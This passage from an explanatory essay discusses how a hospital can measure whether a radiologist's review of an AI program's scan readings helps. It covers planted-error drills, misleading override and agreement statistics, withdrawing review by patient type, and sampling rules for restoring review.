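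The rate of saves is the rate of serious failures multiplied by the chance that the reviewer stops one. A hospital can measure that chance by planting failures in drills. If she catches 40 of 100, her true rate is probably between 30 and 50 percent. This estimate will be too high if planted failures are easier to spot than real ones, or if she is more attentive because she expects a drill. At a catch rate of 40 percent, review is worthwhile if serious failures occur more than once in 8,000 cases. The hospital can check whether they are that common using records from many hospitals, since rare events are more likely to appear in a larger set of cases. It should also compare her with a cheaper safeguard, such as an automatic dose limit.

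### Figures that look like evidence

A hospital can learn very little from a low number of overrides. A radiologist who overrides the program ten times in 10,000 scans may have caught ten dangerous errors, or she may have stopped checking the scans herself. The hospital could find out which by planting errors in the program's readings and seeing whether she catches them.

High agreement with the program is just as ambiguous. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases, apparently because the recommendation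 changed how much a judge risked by being lenient. A judge may agree with an algorithm because doing so protects her from some of the blame if things go wrong.

Good average accuracy can mislead in two ways. A team that is right 98 percent of the time may be making results worse if the program alone is right 99 percent of the time. The average may also combine very good overrides with very bad ones, as it did at Zalando. Stories about errors people have caught are also poor evidence, because staff remember a tumour that the program missed but may never hear about a correct answer that somebody changed.

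### Withdrawing review in stages

Overrides often help with some types of case and hurt with others, so a hospital should test each type separately. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) reports that managers' overrides at a car-parts retailer reduced profit overall but beat the pricing tool on products whose sales were still growing. The tool may have had less history to learn from for those products.

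In the ledger, the radiologist's overrides improved accuracy for patients with implants and reduced it for everyone else. If the hospital keeps her review only for patients with implants, it gains 45 correct answers instead of losing 140. It should choose which types of patient she reviews before looking at the results, or confirm the choice on new scans, because among 20 types where overrides made no difference, about one would show a statistically significant effect by chance.

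The hospital should then check a random sample of the scans she no longer reviews. Suppose specialists read 400 of those 8,000 scans without seeing the program's answers, and find that the program got eight wrong. That suggests an error rate of about 2 percent, or 160 errors in all. In the ledger, the radiologist corrected 50 of those, about 31 percent, and spoiled 3 percent of the correct answers. At those rates, her crossover point is a program error rate of about 9 percent, so the program would have to get much worse before she corrected more answers than she spoiled.

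The hospital can also use the sample to decide when to bring review back. If it restores review whenever 400 sampled scans contain 20 or more errors, it will almost never do so by chance while the error rate is 2 percent, and it will almost always detect a rise to 9 percent. Twenty errors is only 5 percent, so review returns a little early, giving staff time to find out what went wrong. The sample is too small to detect very rare failures, so the hospital should also restore review after a single serious error of a kind it has listed in advance.

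Radiologists who no longer see routine scans need regular drills with planted errors, and those whose scores fall should practice more before anyone relies on them in an emergency. The hospital should repeat the tests when it updates the program, buys a new scanner or starts serving a different group of patients. Before an update, it can run both versions on the same scans without acting on the new one's answers, then have specialists check the scans where the two versions' answers differ.

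Before the hospital withdraws any review, it should put all these rules in writing and name someone who can restore review without asking the managers whose budget benefits from the savings. It also needs enough staff to restore review when the rules require it. Reviewing 8,000 scans at three minutes each takes 400 hours of radiologists' time, which won't be available if the hospital has already cut those hours.
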